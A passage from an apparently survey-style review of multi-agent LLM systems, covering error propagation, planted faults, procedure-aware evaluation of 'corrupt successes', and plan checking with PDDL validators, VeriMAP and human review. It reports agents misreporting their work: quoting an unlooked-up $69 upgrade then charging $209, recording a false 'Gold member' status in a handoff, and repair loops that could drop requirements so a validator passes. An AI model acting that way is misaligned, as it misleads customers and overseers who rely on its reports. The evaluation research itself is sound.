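In the arithmetic chain, latent errors reached more stages as the chain got longer. With three stages, an error planted near the start corrupted 0.9 later stages on average, and with seven stages it corrupted 4.7. Failed tool calls corrupted no later stages at any chain length.

Most of that growth comes from the design, because a stage that receives a wrong number and calculates correctly will produce another wrong number. Three of the four faults in the average corrupted every later stage, or *n* − 2 stages in a chain of *n*. With seven stages, each of those three faults corrupted five stages and ambiguous delegation corrupted 3.7, so the average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 3.7)/4 ≈ 4.7. The model sometimes stopped the spread, but only when the fault was ambiguous delegation.

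Agents in a conversation have more opportunity to object, so Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in a group and tracked which agents came to rely on it. They tested six agent frameworks and fitted a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

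where the product covers every agent $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. $\beta$ is the chance of adopting the claim from one agent that holds it, and $\delta$ is the chance of dropping it in a given round. For a group in which everyone talks to everyone, the fitted $\beta$ was 0.37. An agent that reads the claim from one other agent therefore adopts it 37% of the time, and one that reads it from three adopts it 75% of the time, even if all three got it from the same source.

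| Arrangement | Share of agents holding the claim at the end | Fitted $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 100% | 0.000 |
| Layers, each passing messages on | 92% | 0.005 |
| Layers with messages within each layer | 82% | 0.020 |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 98% | 0.025 |

The values of $\delta$ are very low, so agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it. An orchestrated system resembles the first row, where everything passes through one agent. These figures count agents that rely on the claim, not wrong final results.

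Xie and colleagues also derive an early warning condition. A small error should grow when $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the communication network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into each other. The condition never holds in a strictly one-way pipeline, a common arrangement, because nothing feeds back and $\rho(A)$ is zero. Yet an error at the first stage of such a pipeline can still reach the last, as it did in the arithmetic chain. A software layer that traced claims to their origin and intervened kept the error from spreading through the group in at least 89% of runs.

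Kim, Gu and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator holds this to 4.4 times. These often-quoted figures are easy to misread here because they estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. The share of tasks that failed changed much less. It was 53.4% for single agents, 63.0% for separate agents (1.18 times the single-agent rate) and 53.7% for orchestrated teams (1.01 times).

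### What a system needs to recover

Chen, Gu and colleagues found one condition under which a model recovered from latent faults. In 24 pairs of runs, it recovered 16 times (67%) when given the correct value from the stage before the fault and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. With the permission but not the value, it recovered twice (8%), the same rate as with no permission at all. The researchers conclude that the recoveries were mostly due to the value, and that the result doesn't show a model detecting such faults by itself.

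This matches the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which workers rarely rejected impossible sub-goals unless they had the relevant facts. A real system doesn't come with a trusted value for each stage, so its designer has to keep correct information somewhere the fault can't corrupt it.

One way to do that is to send the information by two routes. Zhou and colleagues compared three workflows. In the first, a planner, a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker passed messages in sequence. In the second, a supervisor delegated to a worker and judged the result. The third added a direct connection from the worker to the decision-maker. With faults in the messages, the first two completed 3.3% and 3.2% of tasks, and the third completed 53.0%. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers interfered with one route and left the other intact. When a fault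 reached both routes, the advantage disappeared.

A worker can also recover by looking again. In one set of web administration tasks, a worker lost the result of a lookup but could continue browsing. Of 110 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 82 later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that did not obtain another table all failed. Switching models helped much less than changing the workflow. Across the runs that Zhou and colleagues could compare directly, adding the second route rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

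A system can fail even with correct information if its checker isn't allowed to act on it. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three existing systems running on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. It measured robustness as the share of tasks a system still solves with a fault, out of those it solves without one. One of the systems, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends bad answers back for revision. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust every answer unconditionally and then introduced errors. GPT-5 obeyed, and the system scored 6.3%. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the errors, so the system scored 70.6%.

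Some communication faults did little damage. MetaGPT kept a score above 93% when Jia and colleagues duplicated messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents. These faults left the content of the messages unchanged, and MetaGPT's ordinary code could filter out the duplicates and irrelevant messages. Zhou and colleagues, who saw near-total failures, had removed or altered the content.

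### Which planted faults resemble a wrong plan

Most of these faults are bad data, such as a false claim, a corrupted value or an incomplete message, which can ruin a run even when the plan is right. Only a few experiments changed the plan itself.

Jia and colleagues test a fault they call critical information loss, in which they remove essential constraints from a planner's output. It is the closest match to the helmet run, where the plan left out EN 397. With this fault, MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of the tasks, while Camel, a system in which two agents talk in turn, solved about 67%. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared message pool, where later agents can find what the plan left out. The helmet workers would have had the same chance if they could have read the buyer's request and acted on it. The scores need some caution because the paper defines this fault as a planning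 error but discusses its results under memory errors.

Jia and colleagues also gave systems impossible plans, with circular dependencies or tools that don't exist. MetaGPT's score fell to 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic stayed above 89%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to Table-Critic's loop of criticism and revision, but MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the difference in tasks may explain part of it. A plan that calls a missing tool can also produce an error when an agent tries to use the tool, whereas the helmet plan produced no error.

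Both systems scored even lower when Jia and colleagues made the user's request vague or contradictory. MetaGPT scored at most 13.7%, and Table-Critic scored between 17% and 41%. In their example, "sort by revenue descending" becomes an instruction to organize the data appropriately. No planner could reliably recover the original request from that, so these low scores don't show bad planning.

| Planted fault | What it resembles | Tasks completed despite the fault |
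|---|---|---|
| Constraints removed from the plan | A plan that omits a requirement | over 90% (MetaGPT), about 67% (Camel) |
| Plan that no one can carry out | A wrong plan that may produce an error | 44–56% (MetaGPT), over 89% (Table-Critic) |
| Ambiguous delegation | A badly worded subtask | 30% |
| Premature action | Steps in the wrong order | 0% |
| Corrupted context, conflicting outputs | Bad data | 0% |

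The first two rows show robustness scores, and the others come from the arithmetic chain. Premature action matches less closely than the others, but it resembles what the agent did when it calculated quarterly revenue before it had all the figures.

A plan also specifies who does each part, and Chen, Gu and colleagues tested this assignment separately on 26 tasks with a known best route. A router that relied on keywords and labels was right on all 16 tasks with accurate labels and wrong on all 10 with missing or misleading ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on all 26. A simple text-matching program that read the task descriptions was also right on those 10, so reading the description was enough to route them correctly.

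Another test compared Claude's plans for short arithmetic problems with a three-step reference plan. Claude reproduced every step when told to divide the problem, but produced only 37% of the reference plan's intermediate results when told to solve it in one go. It got the right answer every time under both instructions.

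## Evaluations that score the procedure separately from the outcome

Most of the experiments with planted faults judged a run by its final result, and benchmarks for agents usually do the same. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, gives an agent a written policy and a set of tools for serving an airline's or shop's customers, while another model plays the customer. According to *Counsel* (2026), the benchmark compares the database with a known goal state at the end of the conversation and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as a price.

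A score based only on the outcome passes corrupt successes, which are successful runs that broke rules along the way. It also fails runs like the helmet run without showing that the steps were sound and the plan was wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that a single pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

Some passing runs break no rule but are still poor work. In *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores runs turn by turn, one agent got a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38 after eight turns of irrelevant searches. *AgentLens* (2026) classes 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs by programming agents as "Lucky Passes" and distinguishes them from runs that took an unusual but valid route. Corrupt success is more serious because the run breaks a rule.

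### Recording what an agent read, changed and said

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked directly for corrupt successes. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reads (which fetch information), writes (which change a record), and communications (messages to the customer). It also records the policy, the tools' responses, the conversation, and the state of the database and session at each step.

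An ordinary log of tool calls shows whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. With the fuller record, evaluators can also run four checks on content. Suppose a customer wants to move a $200 flight to another day, and the policy sets a $50 fee.

- **Data faithfulness** compares what the tools returned with what the agent told the customer. Quoting the fare as $150 fails.
- **Policy faithfulness** compares the policy with what the agent said about it. Calling the change free fails.
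- **Policy compliance** compares the policy with what the agent did. Changing the booking without the customer's confirmation fails if the policy requires one.
- **Execution consistency** compares what the agent said it did with what it did. Announcing a change that it never made fails.

These checks make up procedural integrity, one of the method's four axes. Of the other three, utility is the benchmark's own success score, and efficiency covers turns, time, tokens, tool calls and wasted effort. Interaction quality covers the customer's experience, including how often the customer has to reply, how long the agent's messages are, and whether the agent respects the customer's stated wishes and answers direct questions.

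Cao and colleagues then apply a gate to every success:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

$U$ is the benchmark's score. The next four factors are policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness, and the last two are adherence to the customer's intent and fulfilment of questions. Each is 0 or 1, so one failed check disqualifies the run. The gate leaves out tone, personal data and account identity because every model scored perfectly on those.

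### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 was also the judge for the six checks, for which it received the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript.

| Model and domain | Runs that succeeded | Runs that also passed the gate | Corrupt share of successes | Tasks solved in all four attempts | Same, with the gate |
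|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The gate reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in retail. Mistral answered customers' questions in 99% of airline runs but reported data faithfully in only 45%, so a good score on one measure doesn't imply a good score on another.

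The requirement to succeed in all four attempts comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which calls it pass^k and proposes it for work that needs consistency. GPT-5 passed the gate at least once on 87% of retail tasks but in all four attempts on only 24%, so it could do most of the tasks properly but not consistently.

GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as the other models', which could have biased the comparison. But Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs flagged as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. Without the false alarms, the airline shares fall only to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 74% for Mistral. Reading the flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed.

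Scoring the process usefully may require a strong judge model. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether a process score adds information once the outcome and cost are known. Scores from four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters added no measurable information, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter model did.

The gate weighs all violations equally, so the corrupt share isn't a rate of serious misconduct. Kimi failed one run because it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention the exception for cabin upgrades. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a lower figure from a narrower study of τ²-bench's airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed a record violated policy even though the final state was correct. That study counted calls rather than whole runs and ignored false statements. The three models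 Cao and colleagues tested all date from 2025, so current models may do better.

### An upgrade for $69 that cost $209

In one of Mistral's corrupt successes, a customer asked to upgrade a Newark-to-Chicago flight from basic economy to economy. The agent said the original price was $131 and the new one an estimated $200, a difference of $69. It had not looked up the new price. The customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card, the agent made the change, and the system charged $209.

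The run got full marks because the final database matched the one the benchmark expected. No test of that database can detect the agent's error, which was to charge the correct price for the upgrade after the customer had agreed to a third of that amount.

Cao and colleagues overstate the case somewhat. The $131 they call a fabrication was probably the old fare without some extra, such as insurance. They call it fabricated because the customer had originally paid $161, but the new fare was $340 and the system charged $209, exactly $131 less. Their transcript also shows the agent reporting the $209 afterwards, although they write that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69. The guessed price and the missing consent are still serious violations.

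### Faults in the benchmark

The audit also exposed errors in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, then change it, then add insurance, and the policy forbids all three. GPT-5 refused each request and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but the simulator put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the run got full marks.

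Had the agent made the booking, it would have scored zero. The policy allows new bookings, and the task's written criteria only say that the agent should not cancel or change the old one. But the database check penalizes any change at all. Cao and colleagues identify three faults here: the task left out a legitimate solution, two parts of the scoring contradicted each other, and the simulator ended the conversation too early. (The run still fails the gate, because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a human after the customer explicitly refused.)

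Later changes to τ²-bench's scoring make old and new results harder to compare. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release made model-judged criteria part of the score for most retail tasks, though only 40 of those tasks have any. The release also edited the expected actions or customer scenarios of some tasks without changing their identifiers. Airline tasks kept the database check.

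Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Procedure-Aware Evaluation audits behaviour, so it cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce a correct result, as when the prices-only helmet plan leads to a certified supplier by luck. They suggest recording the agent's reasoning as well, though this takes more time and tokens. In an orchestrated system, an evaluator could start with the plan, which the orchestrator has already written down.

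### The helmet run under the same audit

Every run in the study had a single agent serving a customer, so the percentages don't measure how often orchestrated systems produce corrupt successes. The checks also apply to orchestrated systems, and they may be most useful where one agent reports to another. In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed the customer as "regular", and then wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human agent who would take over. The benchmark gave the run full marks because GPT-5 had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. An orchestrator that received such a summary from a worker would have no reason to doubt it.

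Auditing each handoff this way would not find the error in the helmet plan, however:

| Check | What the evaluator compares | Result for the helmet run |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Prices reported and prices returned | Pass |
| Execution consistency | Lookups reported and lookups made | Pass |
| Policy compliance | Actions and the firm's rules | Pass, if no rule requires a certificate |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the rules and the rules | Pass, since nobody made any |
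| Question fulfilment | Questions asked and questions answered | Pass, since the buyer gets a name |
| Intent adherence | The work and the stated wishes | Pass against the orchestrator's subtasks, fail against the buyer's request |

All four integrity checks pass because every worker followed the orchestrator's instructions. Only intent adherence can detect the error, and only if the evaluator treats the buyer rather than the orchestrator as the user.

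Cao and colleagues suggest using the agent's instructions as the standard for compliance where no explicit policy exists. In an orchestrated system, this would make the problem worse, because a worker's instructions come from the orchestrator. When the orchestrator's plan is wrong, the evaluator would judge the worker against that same wrong plan.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring goal fulfilment, plan quality and plan adherence separately. It points out that an agent can strictly follow a plan that doesn't solve the user's request. The helmet run would get full marks for adherence and low marks for the other two.

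### What a score for the goal needs

To score goal-level correctness, an evaluator needs the user's original request, because the orchestrator's summary of it may omit the same requirement that the plan omitted.

The evaluator also needs a test of the final state, and the Newark and family-emergency cases show how hard it is to write a good one. Comparing the result with a single expected database is simple, but it rejects legitimate alternatives. A more flexible test checks for the required properties. For the helmets, it would check whether the named supplier's helmets have an EN 397 certificate and whether any certified supplier is cheaper.

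Finally, the conditions in that test must come from someone other than the orchestrator. If the orchestrator wrote them from its own plan, it would probably test for the lowest of the eleven prices, and D would pass. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, builds its outcome test from the customer's goal and from facts in the task specification that only the customer knows. In a banking dispute, for example, the test checks that the agent disputed the right transaction, and a separate verdict covers whether it made the required disclosures first.

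Benchmark designers can write such conditions in advance because they invent the customers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* notes that deployed services usually have no complete record of the correct outcome, a gap software testers call the oracle problem.

### What developers test

Developers can also find planning errors by testing their code before release. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications built on them. The researchers sampled 377 test functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and classified each by hand according to the component it tested.

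| Component | Share of framework tests | Share of application tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and similar resources | 29.7% | about 40% |
| The model, in its role as planner | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that tools and workflows take up over 70% of testing effort. The four most tested components account for 65% of framework tests and 75.6% of application tests, but those four also include outputs such as logs and safeguards such as timeouts. Tests of groups of agents were rare.

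Even the 5% probably overstates how often developers test plans. That category contains only the model itself, so it could include a test that only checks whether a model accepts a certain setting. About 18% of all sampled tests use mocks, stand-ins that return fixed responses, and developers sometimes mock the model to make a test repeatable. A test of the helmet system could supply a fixed plan with eleven lookups and confirm that each one reaches its worker, but it would pass no matter what plan the real orchestrator wrote.

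Developers have practical reasons for these choices. Ordinary code gives the same output every time, while a model's output varies, and judging it often requires another model. Hasan and colleagues cite a cost of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations when a top model is the judge. Tests with the judging tool DeepEval made up 1.1% of the application sample, or about four tests, and none of the framework sample.

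These tests can make individual steps more reliable, but they do little to make the plan more likely to be right. They are also unlikely to catch a plan that gets worse. If a provider updated the model behind the helmet orchestrator and the orchestrator began to drop safety standards from its plans, every test of the price tool would still pass. Hasan and colleagues recommend that developers keep a set of prompts with known good outputs and rerun them whenever the model changes.

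The study covers unit tests in public Python projects, which the researchers began collecting in June 2025, and it counts test functions, not hours of work. Developers may also check plans through benchmarks, trial runs or human review, which these figures would not include, so the study doesn't show that wrong plans go entirely unexamined.

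## Checking a plan before it is carried out

The helmet orchestrator finished its plan before any worker looked up a price. A check at that point could have prevented eleven lookups and a bad purchase, but a checker needs something to compare the plan with. Researchers have tried other agents' judgements, a formal statement of the goal, and the opinion of the person who made the request.

### Judgements from agents with different memories

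An agent that adopts a plan has judged, at least implicitly, that the plan can work. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how that judgement goes wrong. It defines epistemic miscalibration as the gap between how feasible an agent thinks a plan is, given the information it has so far, and whether the plan is feasible given all the facts. The paper is mainly about overconfidence, which produces no error signal because every search in an overconfident plan can run correctly.

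In one case, a planner kept searching for a complete list of the people who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos and their links to senior US officials, but no authoritative list was available. The system answered the question only after it limited itself to the whistleblowers it could confirm.

The helmet plan also looked more feasible than it was, because the orchestrator left out part of the request although it had the whole request. The Theranos planner had instead overestimated what it could find out.

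The paper's remedy, EPC-AW (Epistemic Planning Calibration Agentic Workflow), uses a planner, an executor and a diagnoser, all running on the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. All three see the user's question and the evidence so far, but each also has a private memory. The planner's memory holds attempts that fell short, the diagnoser's holds attempts that worked, and the executor's holds both. The system plans one step at a time, for up to ten rounds:

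1. The planner writes nine candidate plans, each with a sub-goal and an action.
2. Each agent scores every candidate from 1 to 5 for feasibility.
3. Each agent also predicts the scores that the other two would give.
4. The system selects one candidate by comparing the scores with the predictions.
5. The executor carries it out, and the diagnoser judges whether the result meets the plan.
6. If the planner's own favourite was a different candidate, the diagnoser writes a constraint, a short lesson that stays in the planner's memory for later rounds.

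One such constraint tells the planner not to assume, after a web page fails to load, that other routes will work without checking them.

Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways to repair a plan. In both, the agent itself must first decide that its plan is miscalibrated.

| Method | What the system does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | Follows each plan as written | 36.5% |
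| Retry | Rewrites the current step, using the agent's diagnosis | 39.4% |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier step and replans from there | 41.6% |
| EPC-AW | Compares candidates before acting and keeps constraints | 46.3% |

The averages cover six question-answering benchmarks, with three runs of each. Rollback can undo a bad assumption made several steps earlier, which may explain why it did better than retry. The researchers wrote their own versions of both because the teams that proposed the underlying methods had not released code. EPC-AW gained about 11 points over no repair with each of two other open-weight models. All three models are small, and these results don't show whether a frontier model would benefit as much.

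### What produced the improvement

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method on four of the benchmarks:

| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, no constraints | 45.9% | 40.0% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 36.9% |
| Selection only | 46.7% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 10.2% | 35.7% |
| Full method, but selecting by the agents' mean score | 56.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 11.6% | 42.7% |
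| Full method | 58.1% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 15.2% | 46.5% |

Selection alone did worse than no selection on 2Wiki, which requires combining facts from several sources, and slightly worse on average. According to the paper, this is because selection makes the planner explore too little. Results improved only when the system also wrote constraints. With constraints, the selection formula beat a plain average by ten points on HotpotQA, but that benchmark has only 100 questions, and the formula made little difference on Bamboogle or 2Wiki.

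The paper describes the selected plans as those whose evaluations stay stable across agents with different information, but its formula measures something else. If $e_i$ is the score agent $i$ gives a plan and $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average score it predicts for the others, the system picks the plan with the highest value of

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i}\left[\log e_i - \log \bar e_{-i}\right].$$

Suppose all three agents behave the same way towards each of these invented plans:

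| Plan | Own score | Score predicted for the others | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |

The system picks plan C, the only one on which the agents expect to disagree. It also can't tell plan A, which everyone rates as excellent, from plan B, which everyone rates as poor. A measure of stability would favour A and B over C, but telling A from B would also require the average score.

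The formula resembles the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method the paper cites, which favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. A plan that scores better than expected might be good for a similar reason, but the survey method relies on respondents knowing different things. When an EPC-AW agent predicts another agent's score, it takes on that agent's role description but keeps its own memory, so its prediction can't reflect information that only the other agent has.

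The gain in accuracy also doesn't show how many failures came from miscalibration. The appendices contain two case studies but don't count these failures. In both cases, the searches failed to return what the planner needed, a visible sign of trouble that was absent from the helmet run. A written lesson in the planner's memory might also help for reasons unrelated to calibration, which the researchers could test by adding constraints after randomly chosen rounds. To count the failures directly, someone would have to label each failed run by whether its plan could have worked, as Ma and colleagues did for database questions.

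EPC-AW would probably not have caught the helmet error. Under its scoring guide, agents rate whether a plan is precise, well reasoned and sufficient for its stated sub-goal. "Find the unit price for 2,000 helmets from supplier D" deserves full marks. The agents would see "EN 397" in the buyer's question, so one might notice that the plan omits it, but the guide doesn't require them to check whether the sub-goal serves the question. And if none of the agents has seen a certificate, Heng's theorem rules out learning about it from their scores.

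### What a formal validator proves

Computer scientists have checked plans mechanically for decades. They usually write the problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes an initial state, a goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. A validator then replays that sequence. In the simplest form of PDDL, each action $a_i$ changes the state to

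$$s_i = \big(s_{i-1} \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i),$$

where $\mathrm{del}$ and $\mathrm{add}$ are the facts it removes and adds. The validator accepts the plan if every action's preconditions are true in the state before it and the goal is true in the last state. Acceptance is a proof that the plan reaches the stated goal, provided that the initial state and the actions are described correctly.

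Here is the helmet problem in slightly simplified PDDL, with two suppliers instead of eleven:

```
(:action look-up-price
  :parameters   (?s - supplier)
  :precondition (on-file ?s)
  :effect       (price-known ?s))

(:action check-certificate
  :parameters   (?s - supplier)
  :precondition (on-file ?s)
  :effect       (certificate-known ?s))

(:action name-cheapest
  :precondition (and (price-known D) (price-known G))
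  :effect       (supplier-named))

(:action name-cheapest-certified
  :precondition (and (price-known D) (price-known G)
                     (certificate-known D) (certificate-known G))
  :effect       (certified-supplier-named))

(:init (on-file D) (on-file G))
(:goal (supplier-named))
```

The original plan looks up both prices and names the cheapest supplier. With this goal, a validator accepts it. The result changes once the goal is `certified-supplier-named`:

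| Goal | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier-named` | Look up prices, name cheapest | Valid |
| `certified-supplier-named` | Look up prices, name cheapest | Invalid: the goal is not true at the end |
| `certified-supplier-named` | Look up prices, name cheapest certified | Invalid: the certificates are unknown |
| `certified-supplier-named` | Look up prices, check certificates, name cheapest certified | Valid, assuming at least one supplier is certified |

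The validator works perfectly in every row. It can't flag the missing standard in the first row because nobody put it in the goal.

How someone adds the requirement also matters. If they had kept `supplier-named` as the goal and added that both certificates must be known, a plan that named D first and checked the certificates afterwards would be valid, because both parts of the goal would be true at the end.

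### When models write the formal goal

Few users can write PDDL, the formal language that conventional planners read, so researchers have language models translate the request. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system where models draft the PDDL, a conventional planner looks for a plan, and a validator checks it. If the planner or validator reports a problem, an orchestrator picks one of 21 repair agents to fix the draft or the plan, and the system tries again. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to pick the repair agent, using runs by GPT-5-mini that had ended in a valid plan.

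| Benchmarks | GPT-5-mini as orchestrator | Gemini-3-Flash | Trained Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (stacking blocks, deliveries) | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Natural Plan (calendars, meetings, trips) | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Classical planning puzzles | 93.0% | 93.0% (a subset) | 95.8% |

The trained orchestrator costs about 0.4 cents per task, compared with 18 to 22 cents for GPT-5-mini. Its success rate stayed within about eight points on four kinds of problem that were not in its training.

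In these percentages, a run counts as successful if the validator accepts the final plan against the final PDDL, which the models wrote themselves. The helmet plan with the weaker goal would count as a success, so the percentages don't show how often the plans met the original requests.

The repair loop could make this worse. It stops as soon as the validator accepts a plan, and some repair agents can change the problem description. For instance, one trims the initial state and another adds facts to it. An agent could therefore end the loop by dropping a requirement that makes the problem hard to solve. The training data could contain such runs, since the main filter was whether the validator accepted the plan, although a model judge also removed runs with poor reasoning or a poor final plan.

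Mangannavar and colleagues guard against lost requirements. They use one repair agent to check that the PDDL encodes the constraints correctly, and they prompt two others to treat busy times and preferences in the request as hard constraints. But they don't report how many requirements are lost when the request is translated into PDDL. A stricter test would validate each plan against a description written by someone else.

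A developer may also leave a requirement out of the formal model on purpose, to keep the planning problem small. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) use a conventional planner to orchestrate agents that book flights, hotels and taxis. The planner's PDDL model doesn't include the traveller's budget, but the booking agent has it. If the hotel in the plan is too expensive, the agent books a different one.

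Unlike the helmet workers, the booking agent has both the missing requirement and permission to act on it. The rest of the plan may depend on the original hotel, so after the repair the system records the actual booking in the PDDL and plans the remaining steps again. Daneshi and colleagues distinguish this from a failure to book anything, which a retry can usually fix.

The paper's method cannot handle cases where every available option exceeds the remaining budget. It might then have to cancel an earlier booking, which the paper leaves for future work. A planner given the budget and the prices could have avoided the problem before booking anything. The paper demonstrates the design but reports no success rates.

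### Checks that the planner writes along with the plan

Most office tasks are hard to express in PDDL. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) propose a looser method, VeriMAP, in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*. The planner writes each subtask together with its tests, which are either Python code or instructions for a model. The tests run on the workers' results, but the planner has to decide in advance what each step must deliver. A subtask fails if any of its tests fails. The worker gets up to three attempts before the planner writes a new plan, with a limit of five rounds.

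With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the workers, VeriMAP was more accurate than a team whose verifier judged each result against the subtask's instruction:

| Benchmark | One GPT-4.1 agent | Team with a generic verifier | VeriMAP | Wrong results that passed VeriMAP's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 21.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 2.1% |
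| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

VeriMAP's gains over a single GPT-4.1 agent are modest outside MultiHopRAG. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the difference is about three of the 74 test problems. The results also depend a good deal on the planner. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent on competition maths by 9.8 points. With Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, well below both the generic verifier (79.0%) and a single agent (84.4%).

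The last column is the most informative about wrong plans. The paper doesn't say what these percentages are shares of, but most of its figures are consistent with shares of all tasks. If that is what they are, about 94% of VeriMAP's wrong answers to competition problems had passed its tests. The share is high partly because the system keeps trying until the tests pass, but passing them is still weak evidence that a competition answer is right.

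For programming tasks, the tests were often too strict. On BigCodeBench-Hard, they rejected a correct result in 21.6% of cases. If that figure is a share of all results, the tests rejected more than half of the correct ones.

In the paper's main example, the tests caught a failed step. The task was to find a value of *x* at which an equation has no solution for *a*. Workers in both teams proposed 2 and −2, because a denominator is zero at both. At −2 the numerator is also zero, so every value of *a* is a solution. The generic verifier accepted −2, but VeriMAP's Python test rejected it, and the worker corrected the answer.

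VeriMAP's tests, like any that the orchestrator writes itself, would probably leave out the EN 397 standard if the plan did. The workers never see the user's original task, so they can't supply the standard either. Xu and colleagues suggest, on the evidence of a single example, that having to write tests improves the plan itself. This is plausible, since writing a test for whether a supplier is acceptable might lead the planner to include the standard.

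### People who review plans

The buyer knows why the helmets need a certificate and can compare the plan with what they meant as well as what they typed. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface that lets users make this comparison. The interface builds on Magentic-One, the web-browsing team from the blame studies. The orchestrator first asks about anything unclear in the request, then shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the plan, ask for a new one or accept it, and no work starts until they accept.

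The researchers tested the value of such help on 162 GAIA questions, with GPT-4o running the agents and a model simulating the user. The system solved 30.3% of the questions without a user, 42.6% with a simulated user based on the stronger o4-mini, and 51.9% with one based on GPT-4o that had a human-written solution plan.

Better plans account for only part of that last increase, because the simulated user also answered questions during the run in 10% of tasks and supplied the final answer itself in 18%. The paper doesn't separate these contributions. Unlike the simulated user, real users rarely have a written solution. Still, the result shows that someone with relevant knowledge can help a lot, as expected from the experiments with missing facts.

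Twelve people tried the interface. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add their own preferences, and three complained that the system didn't adopt their changes. The tasks had no planted errors, so the study can't show how many wrong plans people would catch.

### How many flawed plans reviewers notice

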